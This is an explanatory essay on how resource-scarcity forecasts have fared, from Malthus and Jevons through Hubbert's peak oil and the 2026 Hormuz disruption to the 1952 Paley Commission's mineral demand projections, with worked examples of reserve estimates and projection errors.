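# Forecasts of resource scarcity and what happened: from Malthus to the UNEP Global Resources Outlook and energy-transition minerals

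## How scarcity is forecast and how a forecast can be checked

A forecast of resource scarcity is an estimate of whether, and when, the supply of a raw material will fall short of demand. Writers have made such forecasts since the eighteenth century, first about food, then about coal and oil, and more recently about the metals in batteries, magnets and power lines. Many of them were careful and used the best figures of their day, but many of the shortages they expected did not come. The mineral economist John Tilton (2019), in *Our mental models of mineral depletion*, found it hard to identify any past shortage caused by depletion, though wars, embargoes and sudden booms had caused many. Why so many forecasts missed, and whether their record counts against today's forecasts, depend on what the forecaster treated as fixed and what kind of shortage the forecaster meant.

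### Resources and reserves

A resource is a deposit that geologists have found or have grounds to expect, and that someone could extract now or in future, whether or not extraction would be profitable today. A reserve is the part of a resource that a company can extract legally and profitably with current prices and technology. The standard figures for both come from the U.S. Geological Survey. Its *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* classifies deposits by how sure geologists are that the mineral is there and by whether extraction would be profitable.

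A hypothetical deposit shows how metal moves from one category to the other. It holds 1 million tonnes of copper in three zones, and copper sells for $7,000 a tonne.

| Zone | Copper (tonnes) | Cost of extraction ($ per tonne) |
|---|---|---|
| Rich core | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Middle | 300,000 | 8,000 |
| Poor outer rock | 500,000 | 12,000 |

Only the core is profitable to mine, so the reserve is 200,000 tonnes. If the price rises to $9,000, the middle zone also becomes profitable and the reserve grows to 500,000 tonnes. The reserve would grow to the same size at the old price if engineers cut the middle zone's cost by a quarter, to $6,000. In both cases the reserve grows without any new copper being found, and the resource stays at 1 million tonnes. The reserve can also shrink. It would fall to zero if the price dropped to $4,500 or if a permit were refused.

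The same reasoning applies to a whole industry. *Imperfect Measures*, a chapter Tilton wrote in 2001 for the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), ranks all known deposits from cheapest to most expensive to mine. Companies mine each deposit for which the price covers the extraction cost plus the future profit they give up by mining the ore now. The most expensive deposit that meets this condition is the last one counted as reserves.

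### The years-left ratio

Dividing reserves by annual use gives a number of years, and it is tempting to read that number as a countdown. In 1999 the world had zinc reserves of 190 million tonnes and mined about 7.75 million tonnes a year, which made 25 years. Allowing for growth shortens the period. If use grows at a steady rate *g*, a stock that would last *N* years at today's rate lasts only

ln(1 + *gN*) ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years.

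For zinc that meant 20 years at 2% growth and 16 years at 5%.

By 2025 the 25 years had passed. USGS put zinc reserves that year at 240 million tonnes, enough for 18 to 19 years at the current mine output of about 13 million tonnes a year. Even at the 1999 rate, miners would have extracted some 200 million tonnes over that period, more than the entire 1999 reserve. Copper reserves also grew, reaching three and a half times their 1970 level by 2024.

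Proving a reserve takes drilling and engineering studies, and a company that pays for this work now on ore it will mine in 2060 waits decades for a return. According to IIED, companies in many mineral industries have little reason to prove more reserves once they have enough for 20 to 30 years of output. As they mine, they drill further and prove new reserves to replace what they extract. USGS accordingly describes reserves as a "working inventory". The fixed-stock assumption, which treats today's reserves as all that will ever be available, leaves out the reserves that companies will prove later.

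Zinc is typical. In *Are we running out of exhaustible resources?*, Pretis, Hepburn and colleagues assembled USGS figures for 48 commodities from 1957 to 2015 and tested each for a trend. The median ratio of reserves to annual production stayed near 50 years while the output of most commodities rose. The ratio fell only for iron ore and soda ash, in both cases because production had grown so much. Failing to detect a trend does not prove there is none, and some alternative versions of the model produced more downward breaks, though these were unstable. A steady ratio shows that companies have so far replaced what they mined, but it does not guarantee that they will keep doing so. Pretis and colleagues therefore read the ratio together with price and production. Price alone can mislead, because a cartel can raise it without any depletion, and it can stay low for years before exhaustion becomes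 apparent.

### Two ways to think about depletion

The fixed-stock view starts from the undisputed fact that the Earth is finite and people take more out of it every year. Its better-informed defenders concede that reserves understate the available stock and that the whole of the Earth's crust overstates it, and they put the right figure somewhere in between. Compound growth is much of what makes the view persuasive. On Tilton's figures, the copper in the crust would last 84 million years at current output, but only 723 years if output grew by 2% a year.

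Defenders of the view also have reasons to distrust prices as a warning. If traders know little about what lies underground, prices will reflect their ignorance, an objection that IIED credits to the economist Richard Norgaard. Prices also leave out bids from people not yet born, and may leave out much of the damage done in producing a metal. The view therefore implies that people should conserve resources. Thomas Graedel, whose team compared metal use with resources in 2006, said in Scientific American that either the rest of the world cannot live as the developed countries do, or society must learn to provide the same services with less metal.

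Tilton favours the rival, opportunity-cost view, which measures scarcity by what society must give up to obtain one more tonne. In practice, this is measured by the real price, which is adjusted for inflation. Companies tend to mine the best deposits first, so depletion raises costs. New technology and discoveries lower them, and a metal grows scarcer only if the effect of depletion is larger. Aluminium's real price has fallen since 1900 despite rapid growth in its use.

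Tilton's case against counting the stock is strong. Using metals does not destroy them, although it may scatter them too thinly to be worth collecting. Most metals also have substitutes. Aluminium, plastics and optical fibre can each replace copper in some uses. Rising costs would end demand long before the last tonne was mined, so another IIED chapter describes the threat as resources becoming too costly to use. The stock is also very hard to estimate, because it depends on future technology. Even a correct estimate could mislead. The world nearly ran out of sperm whales in the mid-nineteenth century, for example, just as people were switching from whale oil to cheaper sources of light.

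Prices have weaknesses too. Tilton notes that they include only the costs that producers pay, that they can jump during wars and strikes, and that a long decline can end. I think a more serious weakness is that past prices carry little information about ore that nobody has yet needed to mine.

The cumulative supply curve, which IIED's *The Uncertain Future* sets out, deals with this gap. It shows how much of a mineral the world could ever extract at each price with a given technology. The curve for lithium probably rises gently, since seawater holds an almost unlimited amount at a cost not much above the price when Tilton wrote. The curve for copper may rise steeply once miners exhaust the sulphide ores they work today, because they might then have to turn to ordinary silicate rock, which could take 10 to 100 times as much energy per tonne of metal. A century of flat prices would not reveal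 such a rise, and geologists know little about the poorer ores because most data come from working mines. Tilton expected no serious shortages from depletion for about fifty years from 2001 and declined to predict beyond that.

### Depletion, slow supply and withheld supply

People who warn of scarcity may mean that a resource is running out, that supply cannot grow fast enough because mines, refineries or ports take years to build, or that a few suppliers can withhold the material. *Scarcity in a sea of plenty?* (Prins, Slingerland and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, similarly distinguishes physical, economic and political scarcity. Its economic category covers slow supply growth, but also poor roads and markets that work badly.

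Evidence against one of these claims may have no bearing on another. Growing reserves are evidence against depletion, but they don't show that a mine will open by 2030 or that a government will grant an export licence. According to Prins and colleagues, too little refining capacity helped cause the oil price spike of the late 2000s. Russia's cuts in gas deliveries to Ukraine in 2006 and 2009 reduced supplies to the European Union, although the gas was still in the ground.

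Shortages also differ in how long they last. Tilton argues that shortages from causes other than depletion rarely last more than a few years, because high prices encourage new supply and substitutes, whereas a shortage from depletion could be permanent. A brief price spike is therefore poor evidence that a resource is running out, though it may be very good evidence of a bottleneck.

### How a demand projection is built

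Forecasters of slow supply need a figure for future demand. For the metals in energy technologies they usually build it up from the equipment:

demand for mined metal = (units deployed × market share of each technology × material intensity) − secondary supply.

Material intensity is the amount of metal per unit of product, and secondary supply is metal recovered from scrap. Where several technologies use the metal, the forecaster multiplies the terms in brackets for each technology and adds the results. An older version in IIED uses figures for the whole economy. It multiplies population by income per person and by metal used per dollar of income, then subtracts secondary supply. Secondary supply responds most slowly because it depends on what people bought years earlier.

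Suppose a forecaster expects 10 million electric cars to be sold in some future year, half of them with a battery that contains 10 kilograms of a certain metal. Those batteries would need 50,000 tonnes of the metal. If scrap supplies 5,000 tonnes, mines must supply the other 45,000.

Suppose the actual figures for that year are 8 million cars, a 40% share and 8 kilograms per battery. Each factor in the projection was 25% too high. Because the errors multiply (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.95), the projection was 95% higher than the actual demand of 25,600 tonnes. If scrap still provides 5,000 tonnes, mines need to supply only 20,600 tonnes, and the error for mined metal grows to 118%.

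In a different outcome, buyers take 12.5 million cars, the battery's share is 40% and each battery contains 10 kilograms, as forecast. Demand is 50,000 tonnes, exactly as projected, but only because the errors in sales and share cancelled out. Anyone who checked only the total would think the method was more accurate than it was. IIED makes the related point that forecasts that extend past trends are sometimes accurate, but more by luck than foresight.

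### What can fairly be scored

A scenario is a set of assumptions about policy and technology. A projection is what a model gives if those assumptions hold, and a forecast is a projection plus the claim that they will hold. Prins and colleagues cite an example from the International Energy Agency in which the scenario is the policies that governments had announced by 2009, and the projection is that fossil fuels would still provide about 80% of the world's energy in 2030. If governments adopt stricter policies and the share turns out lower, the agency's model has not failed.

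A forecast is right or wrong depending on the outcome. To judge a projection, the reader first has to check its assumptions. If they held and the answer was still wrong, the model was wrong. If they did not hold, it is sometimes possible to rerun the model with the true inputs and see whether it gives the right answer. A scenario is neither true nor false, but the reader can check how close events came to it. This comparison is fair only if the reader chooses the scenario before looking at the outcome, because in a set of five, one will usually look accurate afterwards.

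A supply gap is projected demand minus the output expected from existing and announced projects in the same year. Except for any part covered by stockpiles, the gap cannot appear in later statistics, because buyers cannot use metal that was never produced. Instead, the price rises, some buyers give up or switch to other materials, and recorded use matches recorded supply. A fair check compares projected demand with actual use and projected supply with actual output, and looks at how the price changed in between.

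For any single quantity, the measure is

projection error = (projected − actual) ÷ actual.

A positive error means the projection was too high. A demand projection that is too high usually overstates the risk of shortage, while a supply projection that is too high usually understates it. A projection of twice the actual figure has an error of +100% and a projection of half has an error of −50%, although each is wrong by a factor of two. A simple average of errors therefore gives more weight to projections that were too high.

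For zinc, the measure separates an accurate demand projection from a wrong exhaustion date. Output grew by 1.9% a year between 1975 and 1999. A forecaster who started from the 1997–99 average and assumed 2% growth would have projected 13.2 million tonnes for 2025, about 2% above the rounded USGS estimate of 13 million. If the forecaster had also treated the world's 1999 reserves as a fixed stock, the same growth rate would have exhausted them in about 2019. That date was wrong because the reserves did not stay fixed.

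## Food and fuel: Malthus, Jevons and Hubbert

Zinc, coal and oil in the ground are stocks, which forecasters can try to estimate. Fields yield a new crop every year, so a forecast of food scarcity depends on how fast harvests can grow compared with the population. The most careful forecasts about coal and oil also concerned how long the rate of production could keep rising, and at what cost.

### Malthus and the two ratios

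In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Malthus assumed that people need food and will go on having children. He argued that population, if unchecked, would grow in a geometrical ratio, multiplying by the same factor in each period, while food would grow only in an arithmetical ratio, increasing by the same amount each time.

He took the first rate from the United States, where land was plentiful and the population had doubled in 25 years. For the second he had no comparable evidence. He granted that Britain might double its harvest in 25 years, thought it impossible to quadruple it in 50, and allowed an equal addition in every later period. With a starting population of 7 million, this gives:

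| Years from start | Population if unchecked (millions) | People the harvest could feed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

The population could never reach 112 million, because there would not be enough food. Malthus used the word "checks" for the forces that keep a population within its food supply. Positive checks, such as hunger, disease and war, raise the number of deaths. Preventive checks lower the number of births, chiefly because people who cannot afford a family marry late. He expected population growth to slow and recover in cycles. When the population outgrows its food supply, wages fall and couples put off marriage. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to clear and improve land, food production catches up, and the population starts to grow again.

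Malthus believed that population had always pressed on the food supply, and he criticised the French philosopher Condorcet for placing that pressure in the distant future. His argument contains no date, so people who say he predicted a great famine in the nineteenth century, or a later collapse, have turned an argument about a permanent condition into a dated forecast.

Two of Malthus's claims can still be tested: that food cannot keep pace with a population that grows by a constant percentage, and that population will rise whenever food allows it. Neither held up well after 1800. Britain's population grew from about 10.5 million in 1801 to 37 million in 1901, although by then the country imported most of its wheat. World population has grown from about 1 billion in 1800 to more than 8 billion now. Between 1961 and 2022 it multiplied by 2.6, while the cereal harvest multiplied by about 3.5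 on just over 10% more land. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates that food supply per person rose from about 2,200 kilocalories a day to nearly 3,000. As people grew richer they had fewer children, and the average fell from about five per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two.

Food has become much more plentiful per person, but it has not become steadily cheaper. The FAO's real price index for internationally traded food fell by roughly half between its peak in the mid-1970s and 2000. It then rose, and was back near the old peak in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The FAO also estimated that some 670 million people were undernourished in 2024. Most of them live where people are too poor to buy food or where war keeps it from them, conditions that average supply figures cannot show.

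Malthus was right that no population can double every 25 years for long. The weak point in his argument was the assumption that food production could grow only arithmetically, which he made because faster growth seemed implausible to him. He wrote before synthetic fertiliser and modern plant breeding, and he regarded contraception as a vice and did not expect most couples to adopt it.

### Ehrlich's famine forecast

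The American biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring the battle to feed humanity lost. He wrote that "hundreds of millions of people" would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments started, and he expected the world death rate to rise substantially. Later printings extended the period to the 1980s.

The world death rate fell in the 1970s, though there were famines in Ethiopia and the Sahel, in Bangladesh in 1974 and in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. Famine deaths for the decade are usually estimated at a few million. The forecast of "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, so it was dozens of times too high.

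Ehrlich wrote that he had met nobody familiar with the situation in India who expected the country to feed itself by 1971. But India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, as farmers planted short-stemmed varieties bred in Mexico and gave them more fertiliser and water. The change was already visible when he published, because the 1968 harvest broke the previous record by about a third.

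Ehrlich, who later lost a bet on metal prices, defended *The Population Bomb* for decades. In *The Population Explosion* (1990), he and Anne Ehrlich wrote that at least 200 million people had died of hunger and hunger-related disease since 1968. In a 2009 article, the couple conceded that they had underestimated how fast the new crops would spread. They added that the scenarios in *The Population Bomb* had never been predictions, and that the book's most serious flaw was too much optimism.

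Ehrlich labelled the stories as possibilities, but he made the forecast in the opening passage without conditions. Counting hunger-related deaths changes the original claim. Most of these deaths are of undernourished children who die of infections. They are a grave matter, but they are not the famines Ehrlich described, and they were already common before 1968 and fell over time. His point that high yields depend on groundwater and on fertiliser made with fossil fuels is stronger, but it is a warning about later decades and does not support his forecast for the 1970s.

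### Jevons and the price of coal

Coal brought the argument to a resource that does not grow back. In 1865 Britain used more of it than all other countries together, and the economist William Stanley Jevons, in *The Coal Question*, asked how long that could last. He had good output figures only from 1854. Because coal use rose and fell with trade, he compared two boom years, 1854 and 1861, and found growth of 3.7% a year. The average for 1854 to 1863 was 3.26%. He settled on 3.5% and extended the line for a century from the 83.6 million tons of 1861:

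83.6 × 1.035¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2,607.5 million tons in 1961.

*Coal Production for United Kingdom*, a data series from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), can be used to check Jevons's table up to 1921. In July 1961, the minister of power gave Parliament an output estimate for that year of "not far short of 190 million tons" (Hansard, 1961). The state-owned deep mines alone produced 179.6 million tons (Hansard, 1963).

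| Year | Projected (million tons) | Actual (million tons) | Projection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 117.9 | 117.4 | +0.4% |
| 1881 | 166.3 | 154.2 | +8% |
| 1891 | 234.7 | 185.5 | +27% |
| 1901 | 331.0 | 219.0 | +51% |
| 1911 | 466.9 | 271.9 | +72% |
| 1961 | 2,607.5 | about 190 | about +1,270% |

Jevons projected Britain's coal use to show that its growth had to stop. At the growth rate he assumed, the country would use 102.7 billion tons in the 110 years from 1861. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had 83 billion tons within 4,000 feet of the surface, 1,500 feet below the deepest mine of the day. Jevons concluded that the country could "never advance to the higher amounts". His projection would be one of the worst on record if read as a forecast, which is how two royal commissions treated it.

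He also saw that a better estimate of the stock would hardly change the result. At 3.5% growth, Hull's 83 billion tons would last about 104 years, and a stock 50% larger would last about 115. The extra 41.5 billion tons adds only 11 or 12 years because annual use would be so large by then.

Jevons forecast that more expensive coal would check Britain's growth within a century, perhaps within a lifetime, and that other countries would overtake it in coal output. He expected fuel costs to double by the time the average pit was 2,000 feet deep. He did not expect the coal to run out. He called the mines "literally inexhaustible" because, in Tilton's account, rising costs would end mining first.

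Output did stop growing, peaking in 1913 at 287 million long tons (292 million tonnes). Resilience's *Jevons’ coal question* (2011) attributes much of the industry's trouble to costs. Between 1865 and 1913, the number of miners rose from 315,000 to 1.13 million, while output per hour of work fell by about a fifth as seams became deeper and thinner. In the last quarter of 1925, mines sold 73% of their output at a loss.

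Depletion was only one reason British coal output stopped growing. British owners were slow to buy machinery, and in 1913 they cut only 8.5% of their coal mechanically. German mines became more productive, and after the First World War Germany delivered free coal as reparations to France and Italy, where British exporters had sold theirs. The navy also switched to oil. With better equipment, output from the same coalfields could probably have kept growing for some time.

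Jevons was most wrong about substitutes. He dismissed wind as irregular and water power as tied to particular places, and he thought petroleum was scarcer and less certain than coal. But oil and gas replaced much of Britain's coal, and the country stayed prosperous after losing its industrial lead. According to Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019), coal met more than 95% of energy demand in 1900 and less than 3% in 2023.

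Britain still has about 3.8 billion tonnes of economically recoverable coal, according to *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (2026) in DUKES, the country's official energy statistics. Mines produced 120,000 tonnes in 2025. At that rate the coal would last almost 32,000 years, a figure that grew so large because there was so little demand for coal.

Jevons's growth rate did not hold because he had extrapolated from the fast growth that followed the introduction of steam power. An engineer named Price-Williams had already explained to the first royal commission that a country can introduce steam power only once.

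### Why saving coal could increase its use

Jevons argued that better engines would use up the coal sooner, though his critics expected them to make it last longer. Coal use in an industry is the number of works multiplied by the coal each one burns. When a furnace needs less coal, iron becomes cheaper to make, profits attract new capital, the price falls and people buy more. Eventually the extra furnaces may burn more coal than the improvement saved. Cheaper iron also helps other coal-burning industries to grow.

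Jevons's main example was the steam engine. In 1769 an average engine raised 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot on a bushel of coal. By 1830 the average Cornish engine raised 43 million. Engines that had been too expensive for most purposes became worth installing in mines, mills and ships, and total coal use went up.

Economists now call this the rebound effect, and the extreme case, in which total use rises, the Jevons paradox. If the coal needed per ton of iron falls to a third, for example, iron output must more than triple before total coal use rises. Jevons reported that in Scotland coal per ton of iron fell to less than a third and total coal use grew tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Cheaper smelting can hardly have caused all of that growth, because railways and engineering works would have needed more iron anyway.

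Jevons limited the claim himself, accepting that more careful heating would save some of the coal used by households, which was about a third of the total. Later experience limits it further. Resilience cites a 1941 study by the economist Hans Singer, who found that British industry used 28% less coal in 1935 than it would have without the efficiency gains of the previous eleven years. By then the steam engine had few large new uses left. Jevons had described what happens when a technology is still spreading and demand responds strongly to its cost, but he mistakenly treated this as a general rule.

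### Hubbert's curve

Jevons knew that growth would end but had no method for predicting when. M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, proposed one in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956), a talk to the American Petroleum Institute. He started from the fact that, on a graph of annual output against time, the area under the curve is the total amount ever produced. Output starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. Anyone who can estimate the total therefore knows the area under the whole curve and can draw the part that is still to come.

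For the United States, Hubbert took a published estimate of 110 billion barrels of oil on land, raised it to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved, and added 20 billion offshore. Producers had already extracted 52.5 billion of these 150 billion barrels, and output was still rising. If it kept rising for long, too little oil would be left for the slow decline of ageing fields, so Hubbert concluded that output had to peak at about 1965. Assuming a total of 200 billion barrels instead delayed the peak only to about 1970.

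Later writers usually express the method as a logistic curve. Let *U* be the ultimate recovery, *Q* the cumulative output so far and *k* the initial growth rate. Annual output is then

*P* = *kQ*(1 − *Q*/*U*).

Early on, *Q*/*U* is small and output grows at nearly the rate *k*. As *Q* rises, the bracket shrinks. Output peaks when half the oil is gone, and if *Q*₀ is the cumulative output today, the peak is

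(1/*k*) × ln(*U*/*Q*₀ − 1)

years away. Wikipedia's *Hubbert peak theory* gives a growth rate of 6% for both cases. Starting from 52.5 billion barrels at the beginning of 1956, the formula puts the peak in 1966 for 150 billion barrels and 1973 for 200 billion, close to the dates Hubbert read off his drawings.

The date of the peak therefore depends somewhat on the estimate of *U*, and geologists' estimates differed by much more than 50 billion barrels. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists rival figures from the early 1960s, including 590 billion barrels, which Vincent McKelvey of the U.S. Geological Survey described as conservative. With that figure, the same formula gives a peak in about 1995. Hubbert and McKelvey continued to quarrel into the 1970s.

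US output peaked in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day. It then fell even though the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973–74 and companies drilled far more wells, which is good evidence that the easily found oil was running down. Hubbert's reputation rests on this result, but the 1970 date came from his higher case, and according to AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, he had added the extra 50 billion barrels arbitrarily. His lower case put the peak five years too early. He also underestimated peak output. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* gives his figure as around 3 billion barrels a year, about 15% below actual output in 1970. Even so, an error of five years at most is very good for a forecast made 14 years ahead.

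The 1970 US production record held for almost half a century. Output fell to 5 million barrels a day in 2008. Companies then combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with water under high pressure, and began to produce oil from shale and other dense rock that had been useless to them. Annual output passed the old record in 2018. It averaged 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, and the US Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) forecast 13.8 million for 2026. Shale and similar rock now provide roughly two-thirds of the total. The country has produced more than the 200 billion barrels of Hubbert's higher case and is still producing.

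Hubbert's own paper contains an example of this. Oil output in Illinois peaked soon after 1905, declined for 25 years, and then rose to a second and much higher peak in 1940. The second peak came because, from 1937, explorers used the seismograph to find fields that surface geology had missed. Hubbert therefore knew that a production curve could have several peaks. But his national estimate counted only oil recoverable by the methods then in use, and he expected better methods to slow the decline without moving the peak. This is a weaker form of the fixed-stock assumption, because he included undiscovered oil but allowed little for better technology.

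Hubbert's world forecast was less constrained than his US forecast, because the world had used a much smaller share of its oil. He assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and a peak production rate two and a half times the rate at the time, which put the peak at about 2000. World output kept rising after 2000, and cumulative production has passed 1,250 billion barrels.

### Was there a world peak?

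Two retired oil geologists, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, revived the method in "The End of Cheap Oil", published in Scientific American in March 1998. They restricted the claim to conventional oil, which flows from ordinary wells without the special treatment that tar sands or shale need. They thought official reserves were inflated, partly because several members of the oil cartel OPEC had sharply raised theirs in the 1980s, when reserves helped to determine export quotas. They also counted later upward revisions to a field's reserves in the year the field was found, and on that basis discoveries had been falling since the 1960s. They estimated that about 1,800 billion barrels would ever be recovered, of which the world had already used some 800 billion. They forecast that output of conventional oil would start to decline before 2010.

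The forecast came close for conventional crude. The International Energy Agency's 2018 *World Energy Outlook* stated that output had peaked in 2008 at 69.5 million barrels a day and had since fallen by 2.5 million, which defenders of the forecast rightly cite. But after about a decade, output was still within 4% of the peak. OPEC's production limits and cheaper competition from shale may also have contributed to the decline, so it does not by itself prove a geological limit.

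Oil buyers rarely care which kind of rock their fuel came from, and total supply grew from about 75 million barrels a day in 1998 to about 106 million in 2025. Campbell and Laherrère knew about the tar sands and heavy oil but argued that the industry would lack the time and money to expand their production quickly enough. They underestimated how fast unconventional oil production could grow. US output from shale and similar rock rose from less than 1 million barrels a day in 2010 to nearly 8 million in 2019.

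Their title also made a claim about price. The table gives rounded annual average prices for Brent, the main international benchmark, and the last column adjusts them for US consumer price inflation.

| Year | Price ($ per barrel) | Price in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 13 | 25 |
| 2008 | 97 | 145 |
| 2012 | 112 | 155 |
| 2020 | 42 | 50 |
| 2025 | 69 | 69 |

The article's forecast looked right for the first fifteen years. The real price of oil rose about sixfold, although from an unusually low level in 1998. High prices then paid for the drilling that brought prices down again. In real terms, oil in 2025 cost less than half as much as in 2012 but almost three times as much as in 1998. The article was a better guide to whether oil would become expensive than to whether it would become scarce.

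### The oil disruption of 2026

In 2026 oil supply fell and prices jumped. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Crisis Becomes the Biggest Threat to Energy Security, IEA Says* (2026) reports that the crisis began in February, after US and Israeli strikes on Iran. It disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf. The strait had carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day, or a fifth of what the world uses. gCaptain's *IEA Warns Oil Market Risks Mount as Hormuz Disruptions Drain Inventories* (2026) reports that the market had begun to recover in July, but by August renewed fighting was again disrupting exports and draining stocks.

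The cause is conflict. Producers in the Gulf shut wells because they could not ship the oil, not because the fields were exhausted, and EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) shows some of the wells reopening. In September the region had less output shut in than at any time since the hostilities began, as exporters used naval convoys, pipelines that bypass the strait and transfers between ships.

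The agency's November forecasts fit the same explanation. According to a Chinese news report, 每日经济新闻's *EIA：2026年WTI均价预计88.29美元/桶* (2026), it expected world output of 101.7 million barrels a day in 2026 and 108.4 million in 2027, with Brent at $97 in 2026 and $86 in 2027. If depletion had caused the shortfall, output would not rise by 6.7 million barrels a day in a year. The agency expected demand in 2026 to exceed output by 0.7 million barrels a day, which buyers would have to cover from stocks. Even before correcting for inflation in 2026, $97 is far below the real price of 2012.

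Depletion may have made the world more exposed to such a crisis. Campbell and Laherrère had warned that as fields elsewhere declined, importers would depend more on five countries around the Gulf. Shale reduced that dependence, but it could not quickly replace the lost oil. In October the EIA expected US output to be only 0.2 million barrels a day higher in 2026 than in 2025, despite the high price. Its 2027 forecast assumes that more oil will leave the Gulf. In November the agency lowered its forecast of world output in 2027 by 1.2 million barrels a day.

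## Projections of mineral demand made in 1952 and 1981

Jevons projected Britain's demand for coal by extending a single growth rate. By the mid-twentieth century, economists were projecting demand for dozens of materials and linking each projection to a forecast of the whole economy. Other economists later compared projections from two of these studies, published in 1952 and 1981, with actual use. Most of the projections they checked were too high, although the first study had underestimated economic growth and the second had probably overestimated it.

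### The Paley Commission

Raw material prices jumped after the Korean War began in 1950, and Americans worried about losing their foreign supplies. In January 1951 President Truman appointed a commission under William Paley, the head of the broadcaster CBS, to study the country's long-term needs. The commission published a five-volume report, *Resources for Freedom*, in June 1952, after the price boom had ended.

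The commission expected demand to grow substantially, but it did not expect any mineral to run out. It thought the country could get more of some materials only at a higher cost, which is close to the opportunity-cost view that Tilton later defended. Looking back at the report in 1987, Hans Landsberg quoted its summary of what was running out: "the evident, the cheap, the accessible." The commission also feared that a war would cut off supplies.

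To project demand for 1975, its economists first projected the growth of the US economy and of main components such as construction and machinery. They then related the use of each mineral to these totals, allowing for known substitution trends. They assumed relative prices would not change.

### How the projections compared with actual use

In 1975 the Yale economist Richard Cooper, in *Resource Needs Revisited*, compared the commission's 1975 projections for 24 minerals with consumption in 1972. The commission had said that 1975 could be read as some time in the 1970s. The year 1972 suited the comparison because, like 1950, it was a year of economic recovery, and it came before the panic buying of 1973 and the recession that followed. Stopping three years early would normally make a projection look too high, but by 1972 the economy had already exceeded the commission's 1975 figures in every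 category. The table gives six of Cooper's results, and its metal figures cover only newly mined metal.

| Mineral | Projected growth, 1950–75 | Actual growth, 1950–72 | Projection error | Price change, 1950–72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | +1,845% | +473% | +239% | +69% |
| Cobalt | +344% | +71% | +160% | +36% |
| Tin | +18% | −25% | +57% | +86% |
| Copper | +43% | +31% | +9% | +139% |
| Petroleum | +109% | +137% | −12% | +35% |
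| Aluminium | +291% | +382% | −19% | +41% |

The projections were too high for 17 of the 24 minerals. Half were within 20% of actual consumption. The median absolute error was 22%, but the mean was 46%, largely because of magnesium, cobalt and titanium. It is a little unfair to hold titanium's error of +122% against the commission, which according to Landsberg had warned that nobody could predict titanium use even within wide limits.

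Cooper noted that the high projections were off by much more on average than the low ones, 54% against 26% by his figures. Most of that difference arises because percentages make high projections look worse. Measured as ratios, the typical high projection was wrong by a factor of about 1.45 and the typical low one by about 1.39. The commission's bias was mainly in the number of minerals for which it projected too much demand.

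Its economic forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. It expected national output to double by 1975, but output had already grown by 123% by 1972. It expected spending on consumer durables, such as cars and refrigerators, to rise by 40%, but spending tripled. The commission found it hard to see how Americans would pay for more than 60 to 75 million telephones in 1975, but they had 116 million by 1972.

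Landsberg considered the growth forecast of 3.0% a year close to the actual 3.3%, while Cooper put it about 20% too low by 1975. Much of the disagreement comes from their different end points. Landsberg measured growth to 1975, a year of deep recession, and Cooper measured it to 1972 and assumed the trend would continue. Cooper's method is better for a long-term projection, because a recession in the final year is weak evidence of the 25-year trend.

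The economy grew faster than the commission expected and mineral use usually grew more slowly, so its largest error was in the amount of material needed per dollar of output. Copper is the clearest example. The commission's figures implied that copper use per dollar would fall by 28%, but by 1972 it had fallen by 41%. The projected ratio was therefore about 22% too high. The forecast of output was about 10% too low, which partly offset this error and left the projection of copper use only 9% too high.

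The energy projection also looks more accurate in total than for individual fuels. The commission expected total energy use to rise by 97%, close to the actual 112%, but its projection was 45% too high for coal and 37% too low for natural gas. Railways switched from steam to diesel, and households from coal to oil, gas and electricity, faster than the commission had expected.

Landsberg judged the commission more kindly than Cooper did because he asked whether it had the direction right. He was not a neutral judge, since he worked at Resources for the Future, the research institute that Paley founded after the report, but Cooper's figures support him. Eight of the ten minerals for which the commission expected demand to grow fastest were among the ten for which it did, and the exceptions were cobalt and titanium. The commission was much better at ranking minerals by growth in demand than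 at estimating how much of each the country would use.

### Why Americans used less than projected

Cooper first considered whether prices explained why the commission had projected consumption too high. If the feared scarcities had arrived, higher prices would have held consumption below the projections. Wholesale prices in general rose by 45.6% between 1950 and 1972. The prices of twelve of the minerals rose by about as much or more, and the commission had projected consumption too high for nine of them. The prices of the other twelve rose more slowly than prices in general, but the commission had also projected consumption too high for eight of those, including cobalt and titanium. Cooper called the relationship between prices and the projection errors weak.

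Prices did matter for some metals. Nickel's real price more than doubled, and copper's rose by nearly two-thirds. Cooper suspected that foreign demand had pushed up prices, which may have led American firms to economise. The commission had projected demand in the rest of the non-communist world less carefully, and its estimates were too low for 11 of the 15 products he checked. The world economy had grown much faster than anyone in 1951 thought likely. World demand for tin, however, fell well short of the projection. Tin was the only one of these minerals under an international price agreement, and Cooper wondered whether the agreement had set the price too high.

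The commission had recommended more recycling, but Americans recovered less metal from scrap than it had expected for all six nonferrous metals whose scrap recovery it projected. They recovered less copper and tin from scrap in 1972 than in 1950. This shortfall should have made the country need more mined metal than the commission projected, so the error in the recycling forecast cannot explain why the country used less.

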